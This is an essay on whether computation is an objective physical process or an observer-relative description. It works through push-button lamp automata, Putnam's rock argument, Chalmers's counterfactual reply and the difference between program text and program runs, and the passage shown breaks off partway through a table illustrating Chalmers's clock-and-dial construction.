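# Whether a computation is a process or a description: the observer-relativity of computation

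## Programs, runs and physical implementation

Physical computation is computation carried out by material things such as laptops, pocket calculators and, on many theories of the mind, brains. The mathematical theory of computation, which Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and other logicians built in the 1930s, deals with abstract objects such as algorithms and idealised machines. It does not cover what a physical object must be like to carry out a computation. Philosophers call this the problem of implementation. Some hold that a computation happens in a machine much as boiling happens in a kettle, whether or not anyone thinks about it. Others hold that the machine only changes its physical state, and that people describe the changes as a computation because it suits them.

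The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* opens with the example of someone who pays for a computer and receives an ordinary rock. The buyer should probably get a refund, but it is hard to say what the rock lacks. Like a computer, it has a great many states and passes from one to the next according to physical law.

### From source code to a run

A program is a set of instructions, distinct from any particular run of those instructions on a machine. For example, a program might add up the prices on a shopping list. Its algorithm is the method it uses, which is to start at zero and go down the list, adding each price to the total. A programmer writes the algorithm as source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python that trained people can read but a processor cannot execute directly. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine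 code, the elementary operations that a given family of processors can execute. An interpreter instead works through the source code piece by piece, carrying out each instruction as it reaches it, so the program does not have to be translated into machine code beforehand.

A run is a physical process, occurring at a particular time, in which a machine carries out a program. If the shopping program runs on a laptop at 9:04 on a Tuesday, that run draws current, gives off a little heat and ends almost at once. The program itself has no temperature, and it may be run thousands of times or never. In everyday talk, people use the word "program" for both without confusion. "The program crashed" is about a run, while "the program has a bug" is usually about the instructions.

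Computer scientists use the word "implementation" at every level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, source code implements an algorithm, machine code implements source code, and the running hardware implements machine code. The philosophical dispute is about the last of these relations. The first two hold between sets of symbols, so a mathematician can in principle prove that one matches the other, but hardware is physical and engineers have to test it. From here on, "implementation" means the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that the system really performs.

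### A lamp with a push button

Real programs are too big to argue about in detail, so philosophers mostly argue about finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and rules that determine which state follows which, with or without inputs. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (David Chalmers, 2012) uses a version in which each rule takes the present state and an input to a new state and an output.

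An electric light will do as an example; the textbook *Computer Organization and Design Fundamentals* uses a bulb and its switch to show how simple a state machine can be. Suppose a lamp has one push button. A press turns the lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on. There are two states and one input, the button, which at any given step someone either presses or leaves alone. That makes four entries:

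| Present state | Button | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| OFF | not pressed | OFF |
| OFF | pressed | ON |
| ON | not pressed | ON |
| ON | pressed | OFF |

(The light itself could serve as the output. Here it would only repeat the state, so the table leaves it out.)

The table doesn't specify physical parts such as wires or bulbs. A relay could satisfy it, and so could a microchip, or a child with a candle and matches who knows the rules. A machine's trace is the sequence of states it passes through on one particular run, such as OFF, OFF, ON, ON, OFF. A trace gives much less information than a table, since a short run may never use some of the entries.

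### The simple mapping account

What has to be true of an actual lamp for it to implement this table? The oldest answer, and still the one that everybody else starts from, is the simple mapping account. Peter Godfrey-Smith gave it that name in 2009, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the idea to papers that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1960 and 1967. A physical system S performs a computation C just in case:

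1. there is a mapping from the physical states of S to the states of C; and
2. under that mapping, the physical changes mirror the computational ones. If C has a rule that takes s₁ to s₂, and S is in a physical state that maps onto s₁, then S goes into a physical state that maps onto s₂.

(For an automaton with inputs, the mapping has to cover the inputs as well.)

The mapping in condition 1 must reduce the lamp's continuum of physical states to the automaton's two states. The metal contact inside the lamp may sit slightly to the left or right, for example, and the bulb may be slightly warmer or cooler. The mapping first groups the physical states that count as the same computational state, for instance by putting every arrangement with the contact closed into one class and every arrangement with it open into another. It then labels one class ON and the other OFF. The choice of labels matters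 little for this lamp, because the table is symmetric between its two states and swapping ON and OFF throughout gives the same four entries. For many other devices, swapping the labels would change the table.

In *The nature of mental states*, a reprint of his 1967 paper, Putnam (1975) defined a Description of a system as any true statement that the system has distinct states, related to one another and to its inputs and outputs by the probabilities in a given table. He needed the term because a single system can realise many different automata at once, and each Description picks out one of them. He added in a parenthesis that "everything is a Probabilistic Automaton under some Description". This looked harmless in 1967, because his theory required a Description of the right kind, not just any Description. In 1988 he argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton.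 This was the first detailed triviality argument, that is, an argument that nearly everything implements nearly every computation, so saying that a thing computes tells us almost nothing.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows where the worry comes from. A rock in the morning sun warms from temperature T to T+1, then T+2, then T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101. By the two conditions, it then implements a device that alternates between 0 and 1. Neither condition rules out such a contrived grouping of temperatures.

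### What followed and what would have followed

Much depends on how we read the "if" in condition 2. If it is a material conditional, the condition says that whenever the system was in state p, state q followed, and only an actual case of p without q can make it false. The "if" can also be counterfactual, so that the condition means q would follow if the system were in p, including on occasions that never came about.

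The difference shows in a lamp that looks like the push-button lamp but has a dummy button and a timer that switches the light on at seven each evening. Suppose that between half past six and half past seven someone presses the button only once, at exactly seven. The lamp stays dark until the press, lights at seven and then stays lit, so it does what the table requires in every minute. The fourth entry, for a press while the lamp is on, never applies, and a material conditional counts as true if its first half is never true. So on the "whenever" reading the lamp satisfies the whole table for that hour, and the simple mapping account implies that it implements the automaton.

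On the "if it were" reading, it did not do this, because a press at a quarter to seven would have left it dark and a press at a quarter past seven would have left it lit.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that implementation needs the second reading, which he calls a strong conditional. The dummy lamp fails in both of the ways he distinguishes. The change that did occur was a coincidence and not the result of a reliable connection, and nothing in the lamp's mechanism supports the entry that the run never used. The rock also lacks reliable connections, since a rock at temperature T may warm or cool depending on the time of day. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to the idea of conscious machines, similarly argues that a system does not implement multiplication just because one run can be mapped onto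 3 × 3 = 9. The system would also have to give the right answer for all the other inputs it might have had.

Most philosophers who want to deny that rocks are computers have taken this step or something close to it, often by requiring that one state cause the next. During that hour, a properly wired lamp and the dummy would have gone through the same sequence of presses, light and dark. On the strong reading, only the lamp implemented the automaton, partly because of what each would have done if there had been presses at other moments. This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks of a computation as something that goes on in a machine, because they need to explain how events that did not happen can be part of it.

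### Why the mind comes into it

The question of whether a physical system such as a lamp computes is important mainly because of computational functionalism, the view that implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind or an experience. On this view, neurons matter to a mind only because they implement that computation, and anything else that implemented it could take their place.

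Shagrir (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Computational Functionalism*, calls Putnam the father of computational functionalism, which took shape in the same 1960s papers as the mapping account. Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, imagined a community of robots with the same psychology but different physical make-ups. In one robot, having the "sensation" of red might go with a particular circuit, flip-flop 72, being on, and in its neighbour with something else. Both could still say in the same sense that they had the sensation. By 1967 he was proposing that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He thought the rival view, that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, was unlikely, because its defenders have to find one such state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in.

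Piccinini's *The Mind as Neural Software?* distinguishes the doctrine from functionalism and computationalism. Functionalism holds that a mental state is defined by its role in the system, which may or may not be computational. Computationalism holds that brains compute, but leaves open whether computing is enough for a mind.

If implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind, then any system that implements it has a mind. Chalmers contrasts thought with digestion. A stomach implements some computation, as any physical system does, but a desktop computer could implement the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation isn't what makes the process digestion. Functionalists, however, hold that a system thinks *because* it implements a certain computation. So if a rock implements every automaton, the rock has a mind, and functionalists must either accept that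 or give up their theory. They face a second problem if a system implements a computation only relative to someone's interpretation. Whether the system is in pain would then also be relative to someone's interpretation, which is very hard to believe of pain.

### Three questions and two answers

Arguments in this area often conflate questions that can have different answers. *Implementation as Resemblance* (2020) separates two of them. The first is what distinguishes systems that compute, such as laptops, from systems that don't, such as tables. The second is what distinguishes computing systems that compute the same thing from those that compute different things. *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories*, a 2022 conference abstract, attributes much of the tendency to conflate these questions to confusion about triviality. A third question is whether the answer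 to either one depends on the physical facts alone or on facts about designers, users and interpreters.

For the first question, simulation can be set aside, because a program can model a river in detail even if the river computes nothing. The second question is already somewhat difficult for the lamp. Someone who starts counting while the lamp is dark can label dark EVEN and lit ODD, and the lamp then tracks whether the number of presses so far is even or odd. Someone who starts counting while it is lit will want the opposite labels. The two people will give opposite readings of the same lit bulb, although the wiring and the four-entry table are the same. Whether they disagree about which computation the lamp performs, or only about how to use it, depends on what one thinks a computation is.

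Chalmers holds that every system computes something, since everything implements at least the trivial automaton with a single state, but he denies that every system computes everything. He also holds that one system can perform several computations at once. The machine on his desk, for example, was running a text editor and a clock program, and he sees no single correct mapping from an object to "the" computation it performs. He can accept that every system computes something and that some compute several things because he holds that whether a system implements any *given* computation is "entirely objective".

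*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) approaches the third question from engineering. People who build a computer have a blueprint that matches its physical states to logical ones. Nobody has such a blueprint for a naturally occurring system, and decoding the same physical changes differently can yield a different computation. But the blueprint might only be how engineers know what a laptop computes, while the wiring determines what it computes. If so, the lack of a blueprint for a cell doesn't show that nothing determines what the cell computes.

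At one extreme, a computation is a physical process. In the causal version of this view, the computation is the causal structure of what happens in the machine, which observers can find or miss. At the other extreme, a computation is a description that someone applies to a process. Computing is then observer-relative, meaning that a system computes only in relation to some agent's choices, uses or interpretations. John Searle, who said in 1990 that his wall could count as running a word processor, is the best-known defender of this second view.

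*Computational Implementation* (2016) defends a theory on which a system implements a model just in case the model accurately describes it. Despite the word "describes", this is much nearer to the view that a computation is a process than to the view that it is a description. The model is accurate only if the system reliably moves between its states as the model's instructions require, and no observer can make that true by deciding on it. Putnam's Descriptions also had to be true statements. The description view adds that the describer's own choices about grouping, labelling or what counts as an input help to make the description true. Searle gives those choices the main role, while Chalmers gives them a small one, in picking out which of a system's many computations to talk about.

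## Printed code and running programs, from 1936

In 1936 Alan Turing published "On Computable Numbers", which introduced what we now call Turing machines. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states, a tape divided into squares, and a head that scans one square at a time. Its table contains entries such as "in state 1, with a blank square under the head, print 0, move one square to the right and go into state 2". The machine's construction fixes its table, much as the wiring fixes the table of the push-button lamp. Neither device needs to contain a written copy of its table.

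Turing then showed how to write any such table as a string of letters. The entry above becomes DADDCRDAA. A D followed by As stands for a state, a D followed by Cs (or by nothing, for a blank) stands for a symbol, and R means "move right". He also designed a single "universal machine" that starts with one of these strings on its tape and prints whatever the machine described by the string would print.

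The described machine has a head that moves and prints, while the description is a row of marks. When those marks are on the universal machine's tape, they affect where its head goes next, but on a tape in a cupboard they have no effect. The marks don't have to mean anything. Chalmers points out that a table of random entries still defines a Turing machine, and that something could implement it even if nobody could find a sensible interpretation of what it printed.

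### Three lines of BASIC

A laptop also works from stored descriptions, but with more stages between the text and the activity. The following program is in BASIC, a language for which programmers have written both compilers and interpreters:

```
10 LET N = 3
20 PRINT N
30 LET N = N - 1 : IF N > 0 THEN GOTO 20
```

It prints 3, 2, 1 and stops.

The printed program is ink on paper. Some "if this, then that" statements are true of the sheet. For example, if light falls on it, the ink reflects less than the paper does. If someone who knows BASIC follows the lines, they will say "three, two, one", but this depends mostly on the person. No part of the sheet changes when N goes from 3 to 2.

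Suppose someone types the listing in and saves it as a text file. The disk now stores the characters as patterns of magnetised spots. In the common ASCII code, the digit 3 is 00110011 and the letter N is 01001110. A text editor that opens the file shows the three lines on the screen, while a BASIC interpreter runs them and shows 3, 2, 1. A machine can now carry out the steps, which previously took a human reader, but still no part of the disk changes from 3 to 2.

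A compiler then produces another file on the same disk, with a quite different pattern. Colburn (1999), in *Software, Abstraction, and Ontology*, illustrates the change with c = a + b. It becomes three lines of assembly language, which copy a into a register (a small store inside the processor), add b to it and copy the result to c. These lines then become three strings of 32 ones and zeros. The compiled countdown would likewise contain instructions to store 3, print it, subtract 1 and jump back if anything is left. A processor of the right family would no longer need an interpreter to count down if it fetched this file as instructions, but hardly anyone could now carry out the program by reading it. With the power off, neither the compiled file nor the text file does anything.

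When a user opens the compiled file, the operating system copies it into memory, where the pattern consists of electric charges. Suppose the copy is in place but the processor is busy with something else. The processor has a program counter, a register that holds the address of the next instruction. If the program counter held the address of the countdown's first instruction, the screen would show 3, then 2, then 1. If the part of memory that holds the 3 held a 5, the count would start at 5. Both statements are true of the machine even before the program counter holds that address.

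Then the program counter takes that address and the run begins. The processor fetches one pattern after another, and each helps determine which transistors switch next. A register goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, so there is now a trace. Some statements about the register are true even though this run never tests them. For example, if it had held 7 just before the subtraction, it would have held 6 just after.

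Nearly all the "if" statements that are true of a machine running a program were already true while the loaded copy waited to start. Irmak (2012), in *Software is an Abstract Artifact*, describes a copy of a program in a computer as a set of dispositions of the computer's parts, and an execution as the manifestation of those dispositions. In the same way, a wine glass is fragile while it stands on the shelf, and its breaking is a separate event. Counterfactuals distinguished the working lamp from the dummy, but they can't by themselves distinguish a run from a program that is waiting to start, because a run also requires the machine to go through the states.

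### Whether compiling makes the difference

An interpreter can run the countdown's text file although nobody has compiled it, and the compiled file can sit on a disk for years without counting anything, so compiling is not what turns source code from text into something that computes. Even the paper listing can take part in a run. If someone puts it under a camera connected to a computer with character-recognition software and a BASIC interpreter, the screen will show 3, 2, 1. If someone inks a 5 over the 3 before the camera takes its picture, the count will start at 5.

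Compiling does something more limited. Suber (1988), in *What is Software?*, distinguishes two requirements for a pattern to be readable by a machine. The physical requirement is that the pattern be in a medium the machine can take in, such as magnetic spots for a disk drive or holes in cards for a nineteenth-century loom. The grammatical requirement is that the pattern be in the machine's own language. Saving the listing to disk meets the physical requirement, and compiling it meets the grammatical one. A processor that fetched the BASIC text as if it were machine code would probably crash. But a file can meet both requirements and never be run.

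Suber explains the difference by describing a running program as a pattern in a "controlling position". He imagines two editing programs on one disk, each able to alter or delete the other. Whichever one is running treats the other as data, and the roles could have been reversed. He compares them to two meshed gears, either of which can drive the other, depending on where someone applies the power. A pattern is therefore in the controlling position because it acts on the machine first, not because of anything in the pattern itself.

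This is an improvement, but control alone is too weak a condition. When a text editor displays the countdown, the stored characters control which dots light up on the screen, but no countdown takes place. Suber raises this problem by asking why the text of the Gettysburg Address, typed into a word processor, doesn't count as instructing the machine to show those letters. One way to separate the cases is to change the 3 to a 5, which alters one character in the editor but makes two more numbers appear under the interpreter. For the program to be running, the marks have to control the mechanism in the way BASIC requires, so that the 3 sets the start of the count and GOTO 20 sends the machine back to line 20.

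That condition is close to the simple mapping account with its "if" read counterfactually. The rules of BASIC are a human convention, so people decide which behaviour counts as following this text. But whether a machine behaves that way seems to be an ordinary fact about the machine.

### Carrying out the listing by hand

A person with a pencil can run the countdown too. She writes 3 in a box marked N, says "three", crosses out the 3 and writes 2, checks that 2 is more than zero and goes back to line 20. Turing called this kind of arrangement a "paper machine", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains as a computer implemented by a human. Gamez (2018), in *Computation Theories of Consciousness*, says that his brain can work as a general-purpose computer when he executes a program with pen and paper. Chalmers also says that we can program a brain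 by laborious, conscious rule-following, although he thinks this ability is fairly incidental to what brains do.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor came to disagree. He was responding to Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a program's rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor argued in 1991 that a system instantiates a program only if each symbol directly causes its effect, with no person in between. On that view, the man in the room isn't running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism of his argument, because it implied that the man fails to implement the steps precisely because he sets out to implement them.

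Fodor's condition also seems to exclude too much. When a computer interprets the countdown, the interpreter's machine code comes between the letters on the disk and the numbers on the screen, yet nobody concludes that the countdown isn't running. A better reason for doubting that the person is running the program is that she may get bored and stop at 2. The statement "if N is 2, the next value will be 1" is true of her only as long as she follows the rules, whereas the processor can't choose to break them. This makes her a less reliable implementation, but it doesn't obviously stop her from being one.

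### Hardware, software and patterns

James Moor argued in 1978 that the distinction between software and hardware is practical and doesn't separate two kinds of thing. The distinction seems natural because a processor can carry out the same program as a person with a pencil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moor argued that we can consider a program at the symbolic level, as encoded instructions, or at the physical level, as instructions stored in some medium, and that no program exists without a physical form, even if it is only a sheet of paper. Early programmers sometimes wired their programs directly into the machine. An engineer who builds such circuits may call something software that a programmer would call hardware.

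Suber goes much further and concludes that everything is software. He defines software as a pattern that a machine can read and execute. He argues that any pattern can take physical form and can be digitized to whatever accuracy we like, and that for any finite string of bits, a clever enough person could devise a language and a machine under which the string would do something interesting. Since a pattern only has to be *capable* of being read and executed, every pattern qualifies, including those of the trees in the Yukon and a dirty ashtray. Hardware has a pattern too, so it is also software.

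Irmak objects that Suber confuses having a pattern with being one. Clouds have patterns, but they are not patterns. He adds that a theory that puts Microsoft Word in the same category as the flag of Angola and the skin of a coral snake doesn't explain what software is. Suber anticipates something like this complaint and replies that many patterns could run only under unlikely conditions. He doesn't object to people withholding the word "software" from those patterns, as long as they grant that a suitable language and machine are always logically possible.

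But his argument depends almost entirely on the language and the machine. To make the ashtray print 3, 2, 1, someone would have to build a device that responds to the positions of cigarette ends and counts down when it finds these ones. Suber acknowledges that the purpose such a device would serve is "by no means inherent in the pattern". He also claims only that the ashtray could serve as a program, which doesn't imply that it is running one. Putnam's later claim that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton is about what things are already doing, so someone could accept everything Suber says and still reject Putnam's claim.

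### Proofs about programs

The countdown is short enough to prove correct. The proof uses the claim that whenever the program reaches line 20, the numbers already printed are exactly those from 3 down to N + 1. This is true the first time, when N is 3 and nothing has been printed. If it is true one time, line 20 then prints N and line 30 lowers N by one, so it is also true the next time. N falls on every pass, so the loop must end, and it ends when N reaches 0, after printing 3, 2 and 1. Computer scientists call this the method of inductive assertions. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces it to Turing and John von Neumann, who each used it to prove a small program correct before Robert Floyd gave it a general form in 1967.

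Now suppose that the 3 sits in memory as 00000011 and a stray particle flips the third bit from the right. The machine holds 00000111, which is 7, and it counts down from 7. The proof contains no mistake. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, made this gap the basis of an attack on the whole idea that proof can guarantee how programs will perform. He argued that algorithms are logical structures, so deductive proof applies to them, but that programs are "causal models of those structures" and deductive proof does not. (His "program" is closer to a run, or to the loaded copy, than to a set of instructions.)

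Fetzer's article made people angry. In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published it, critics wrote that he had misrepresented the field, whose purpose was never to provide an absolute guarantee. They may well be right about the field, but Fetzer's distinction still holds, because they accept that a machine can behave differently from what was proved about the text. To draw conclusions about the machine from the proof, we need a further premise, that the machine follows the rules.

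The faulty countdown also gives some support to the view that computation depends on a describer. We say that the machine malfunctioned, which the philosopher William Duncan explains, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, by treating a program as a specification of what the machine is supposed to do. But the charges in the faulty memory still obeyed the laws of physics. Something went wrong only relative to the program's text and somebody's purpose in loading it. Opponents of this view can agree that the machine malfunctioned and add that it still counted down from 7, regardless of what anyone wanted.

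### "Concrete abstraction"

The difference between text and machine has sometimes had legal consequences. Colburn recounts a dispute from the 1990s over a book on cryptography. The US State Department allowed the export of the book, which had encryption code printed in it, but objected to a floppy disk containing the same code. The printed code counted as free speech, while the code on the disk counted as part of a dangerous mechanism. Anyone abroad could have typed in or scanned the printed code and then compiled it, so the disk only saved some work.

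Some writers on copyright had responded to puzzles like this by calling software a machine made of text. Colburn thinks this only makes things more mysterious. He distinguishes software's medium of description, which is formal language, from its medium of execution, which is circuits. Following Fetzer, he denies that an abstract formal system can cause anything in a physical one, or the reverse. Yet the two correspond very closely. To explain this, Colburn adapts "pre-established harmony", an old theory that God sets mental and physical events going in step, like two clocks. In computing, he says, programmers and the designers of processors and compilers take God's place. He borrows the phrase "concrete abstraction" for software, because the program in memory is concrete while its description at any level is abstract.

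Irmak replies that nobody has explained what a concrete abstraction would be. If concrete things exist in space and time and abstract things do not, then something that was essentially both would have contradictory properties. Colburn can avoid the contradiction by saying that he means two things, a description and a set of physical states, but then "concrete abstraction" is only a name for the pair, not an account of what kind of thing software is.

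He may not need the harmony either. A particular copy of the countdown on a particular disk pushes electrons around, even though the text considered as a type, which is what all the copies have in common, doesn't. When a compiler runs, the magnetised spots of the source file help to cause the pattern in the compiled file, and a copy of that pattern later helps to cause the changes in the register. Suber similarly says that software affects machines only when it is physically embodied, and then by ordinary causation.

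Irmak holds that software is an abstract artifact, something people create that has a history but no location. Turning off a computer ends an execution of Windows 7, and breaking a disc destroys a copy, but neither destroys Windows 7. It also survives updates that change its text and its algorithm. For Irmak, a program ceases to exist only when its authors, its copies and all memories of it are gone and nobody will ever execute it again. Steinhart, in *The Existence of Software*, holds instead that software objects are physical and have locations, as a computer virus does. Much of this disagreement is about what the word "software" should refer to, and both views allow a run to be a physical event.

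One of Colburn's remarks bears more directly on whether the run depends on an observer. Early programmers loaded machine code by flipping switches, each of which put a memory element into one of two states. Colburn says that these states count as one and zero only by "an act of stipulative definition". That seems right about the names, but the circuits respond to the states whatever anyone calls them. If the engineers had swapped the names "one" and "zero" throughout their manuals, the same machine would have lit the same dots on the screen.

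### Gamez's planets and Chalmers's cake

Gamez draws a much stronger conclusion from an example in which he follows a program from source code to execution. He wants to know when the planets will align, so he writes a program that applies Newton's equations to the sun and planets. A compiler turns it into machine code. When he loads it, it becomes a pattern of voltages in memory, and when he runs it, the computer's components interact according to the laws of physics. He then interprets some output voltages as a date.

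He then replaces the computer step by step. An orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, could also give him the date. So could a model without clockwork, in which spheres as massive as the sun and planets move under gravity. He could also use the actual planets and note when they line up. In Gamez's view, all these systems compute the same function. But the solar system wasn't calculating anything before he used it, and his using it didn't change how it moved. He compares this to banging in a nail with an iPad, which doesn't require us to suppose that the iPad contains "hammutations". He concludes that computing is a use we make of physical things.

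The final replacement is the doubtful one. Someone who waits for the planets to align and then looks at the calendar has observed the date, and it is a stretch to say he has calculated it. The laptop reaches its date by applying stored instructions to stored numbers step by step, and changing one instruction would change the procedure. Nothing in the planets corresponds to those instructions, so by Chalmers's test, which is based on how the parts of a system affect one another, the laptop and the solar system implement different computations even if Gamez reads the same date from both.

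Chalmers also distinguishes being a computer from performing a computation. He thinks a computer must at least be programmable, which the solar system is not. But because he holds that everything computes something, he would reject Gamez's premise that the planets computed nothing until someone wanted to work out a date. Gamez answers that nobody has produced a convincing theory of what it is to implement a computation, and if he is right, Chalmers has no test to apply.

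Chalmers developed his position in the 1990s against another opponent, Searle, who argued that programs are purely syntactic (symbols and rules for handling them) and so can't be enough for a mind. Chalmers replies that this confuses programs with their implementations. A program is a syntactic object, but an implementation is a physical system in which "circuits and voltages push each other around", much as neurons do. He parodies Searle's argument in *The Conscious Mind* by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough to make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe could never be enough to produce a cake. This is absurd because the crumbliness comes from the flour, the butter and the oven, and the recipe only specifies what to do with them.

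Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, objected to Searle in 1988 that programs are not pure syntax, since any program has "inherent procedural consequences" for what a machine does. The countdown suggests that Chalmers put it better, because the listing has no consequences for any machine until something reads it, and the consequences then depend on what reads it.

The comparison with baking shows that a run can have properties its program lacks, but it leaves Gamez's main question open, because he never denied that voltages affect one another. A cake is crumbly whether or not anyone has read the recipe. Gamez would say that the changes in the register are just as real, but that they are a countdown only for someone who uses them as one.

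## Putnam's rock and the causal reply, 1981 to 2009

The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss anticipated Putnam's proof about rocks with the example of a pail of water, which he raised in a conference discussion in 1978 and William Lycan put into print in 1981. A huge number of microscopic processes go on inside the water. As Lycan put it, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this activity might "simply by chance" realise a human program for a brief period. If it did, computational functionalism would imply that the water had a mind for as long as the coincidence lasted.

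Told this way, the example depends on luck. A functionalist can reply that the coincidence is too unlikely to worry about, or even accept that a pail in which it happened would briefly think. But Lycan's version also allows for "suitable correlations" between events in the water and the states of the program, and it leaves open when we choose them. If we may choose them after the events have happened, we need hardly any luck. Putnam's proof in effect gives a method for choosing them.

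### The proof

Putnam published the proof in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. It starts from a physical claim he calls the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, according to which an ordinary open system (one that nothing shields from its surroundings) is in different maximal states at different times. A system's maximal state is its complete physical condition at an instant. Putnam reasons that radiation and gravity reach the system from some natural clock, which keeps changing and so keeps changing the system. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, describes this as a path through the space of all the physical conditions a rock could be in. The path has no loops, even if the rock looks the same to us throughout.

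Chalmers accepts the principle. He notes that influences from several sources might cancel out and return an object to an earlier state, but a proof that covered only objects that never repeat a state would still be a strong result.

Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton without inputs or outputs that alternates between states A and B. Starting in A and taking one step a minute, the automaton has to go through ABABABA. Let s₁ be the set of all the maximal states the rock is in from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01, let s₂ be the same for the next minute, and so on up to s₇. Because the rock never repeats a maximal state, no maximal state belongs to two of these sets.

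Putnam then defines two larger states. The rock is in state a exactly when it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b exactly when it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆. Philosophers call such states disjunctive because they are defined using "or". The mapping takes a to A and b to B.

| Minute starting at | Set the rock is in | Disjunctive state | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | a | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | b | B |
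| 12:02 | s₃ | a | A |
| 12:03 | s₄ | b | B |
| 12:04 | s₅ | a | A |
| 12:05 | s₆ | b | B |
| 12:06 | s₇ | a | A |

During these seven minutes, b follows a and a follows b, as the automaton's rules require. The proof uses no special feature of rocks or of this automaton. For an automaton that cycles through A, B and C, we could put s₁, s₄ and s₇ under A, s₂ and s₅ under B, and s₃ and s₆ under C. The rock would then implement that automaton too, during the same seven minutes.

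Some readers object that Putnam's states change with time, since he uses clock times to define them. Chalmers considers this a misreading. The times only serve to pick the states out, much as "whoever was on stage at noon" picks out a person who exists at other times as well. Others object that a is not a natural state, just a collection of unrelated conditions. Chalmers doesn't rely on this either, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would do the job. Sprevak points out that perfectly respectable states are disjunctive too. A given temperature covers countless different arrangements of atoms, and one computational state of a PC may cover different electrical signals in different places. (Jack Copeland's objection, from 1996, was that Putnam constructs the mapping only after he knows what the rock did.)

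### Why a rock is not a push-button lamp

Putnam did not extend this result to automata with inputs and outputs, such as the push-button lamp. A rock has no button or bulb, and he thought we can't call just anything a press or a light. We may group internal states however we like, but our purposes restrict what can count as an input or an output.

Sprevak considers what would happen without that restriction, if any mapping were good enough for inputs and outputs as well. A thin layer around the rock is an open system that never repeats, so we could divide its history into minutes and sort them into "presses" and "flashes", as Putnam did for the rest of the rock. To exclude the rock, we have to require inputs and outputs of particular physical kinds. A word processor, for instance, has to take in keystrokes and produce written text, which a rock doesn't do however we map its states.

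With this restriction in place, Putnam drew a narrower conclusion, that any system with the right input and output behaviour implements *every* automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers illustrates this with two machines. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives. The other works out by exhaustive calculation whether the number is prime, but outputs 0 at every step and at the end, whatever the result. The two have the same input and output behaviour, so on Putnam's argument every device that implements the simple machine also implements the complicated one, though one would expect most such devices not to.

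This is a problem for functionalists even though it does not give rocks minds. Behaviourism holds that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists reject it because they think what happens between input and output matters too. But if every system with the right behaviour also has the right internal organisation, requiring that organisation adds nothing to requiring the behaviour. Putnam concluded that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!"

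### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replied that the rock, like the lamp with the dummy button, fails to satisfy the strong conditionals that implementation requires. The rock went from a to b at 12:03. Sprevak imagines that one extra photon had struck it, or that the sun had been a centimetre further away, which would have put the rock in a slightly different maximal state. Putnam's sets contain only the maximal states that the rock actually passed through, so it might have been in neither a nor b. The transition from a to b is therefore unreliable, because such a small disturbance could have prevented it.

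Putnam saw that a sequence of events was not enough, so he tried to show that being in state a *caused* the rock to go into state b. He imagined a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in a at a certain time and what is affecting it from outside at that time. He argued that the being could work out the rock's exact maximal state from this and, given the laws of nature and the outside influences at later times, everything the rock did next. Chalmers objects to the information about later times. If a causes b, the rock's condition in one minute, together with the laws, must settle its state in the next. Putnam's being also uses the outside influences during that next minute, so it does not predict the rock's state from its earlier condition and the laws alone.

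Even if nothing disturbs the rock, it fails to implement some automata, because Putnam's construction leaves out any state that the automaton doesn't enter during the run. Suppose the automaton has four states, with A going to B, B to A, C to D and D to C. The rock's seven minutes still match ABABABA, but nothing is mapped onto C or D. We could assign physical conditions that the rock was never in to C and D, but we would have no reason to think that the conditions assigned to C would lead to those assigned to D. Chalmers, who credits the observation to Joseph O'Rourke, says that Putnam has matched a trace of the automaton, not the automaton itself.

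Putnam had a reply to one such objection, that a causes b only if the rock would *not* have gone into b had it not been in a. On the philosopher David Lewis's theory, whether that is true depends on what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours, and Putnam considered this kind of similarity even vaguer than the notion he was trying to explain. Chalmers answers that his own conditionals don't involve comparing worlds. They require the system to go into b however it came to be in a, in all or perhaps most situations. He compares this to the law of gravity, which would hardly be a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual conditions.

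### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then showed how to get around his own objections. He supposed that the system contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, which makes the transitions reliable. The dial is a part that has as many settings as needed and stays at whichever one it is in, which provides for the states that never come up. He claimed that every system with both parts implements every automaton without inputs.

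We can check this for the four-state automaton. We write [i, j] for the physical state in which the clock is in its i-th state and the dial is at j. The dial is at 1 on the actual run, so the system goes through [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on. We assign these alternately to A and B. That leaves C and D, so we assign [1, 2] to C and the states that would follow it alternately to D and C.

| Automaton state | Physical states assigned to it | What they lead to |
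|---|---|---|
| A | [1, 1], [3, 1], [5, 1], … | [2, 1], [4, 1], [6, 1], …, which are all B |
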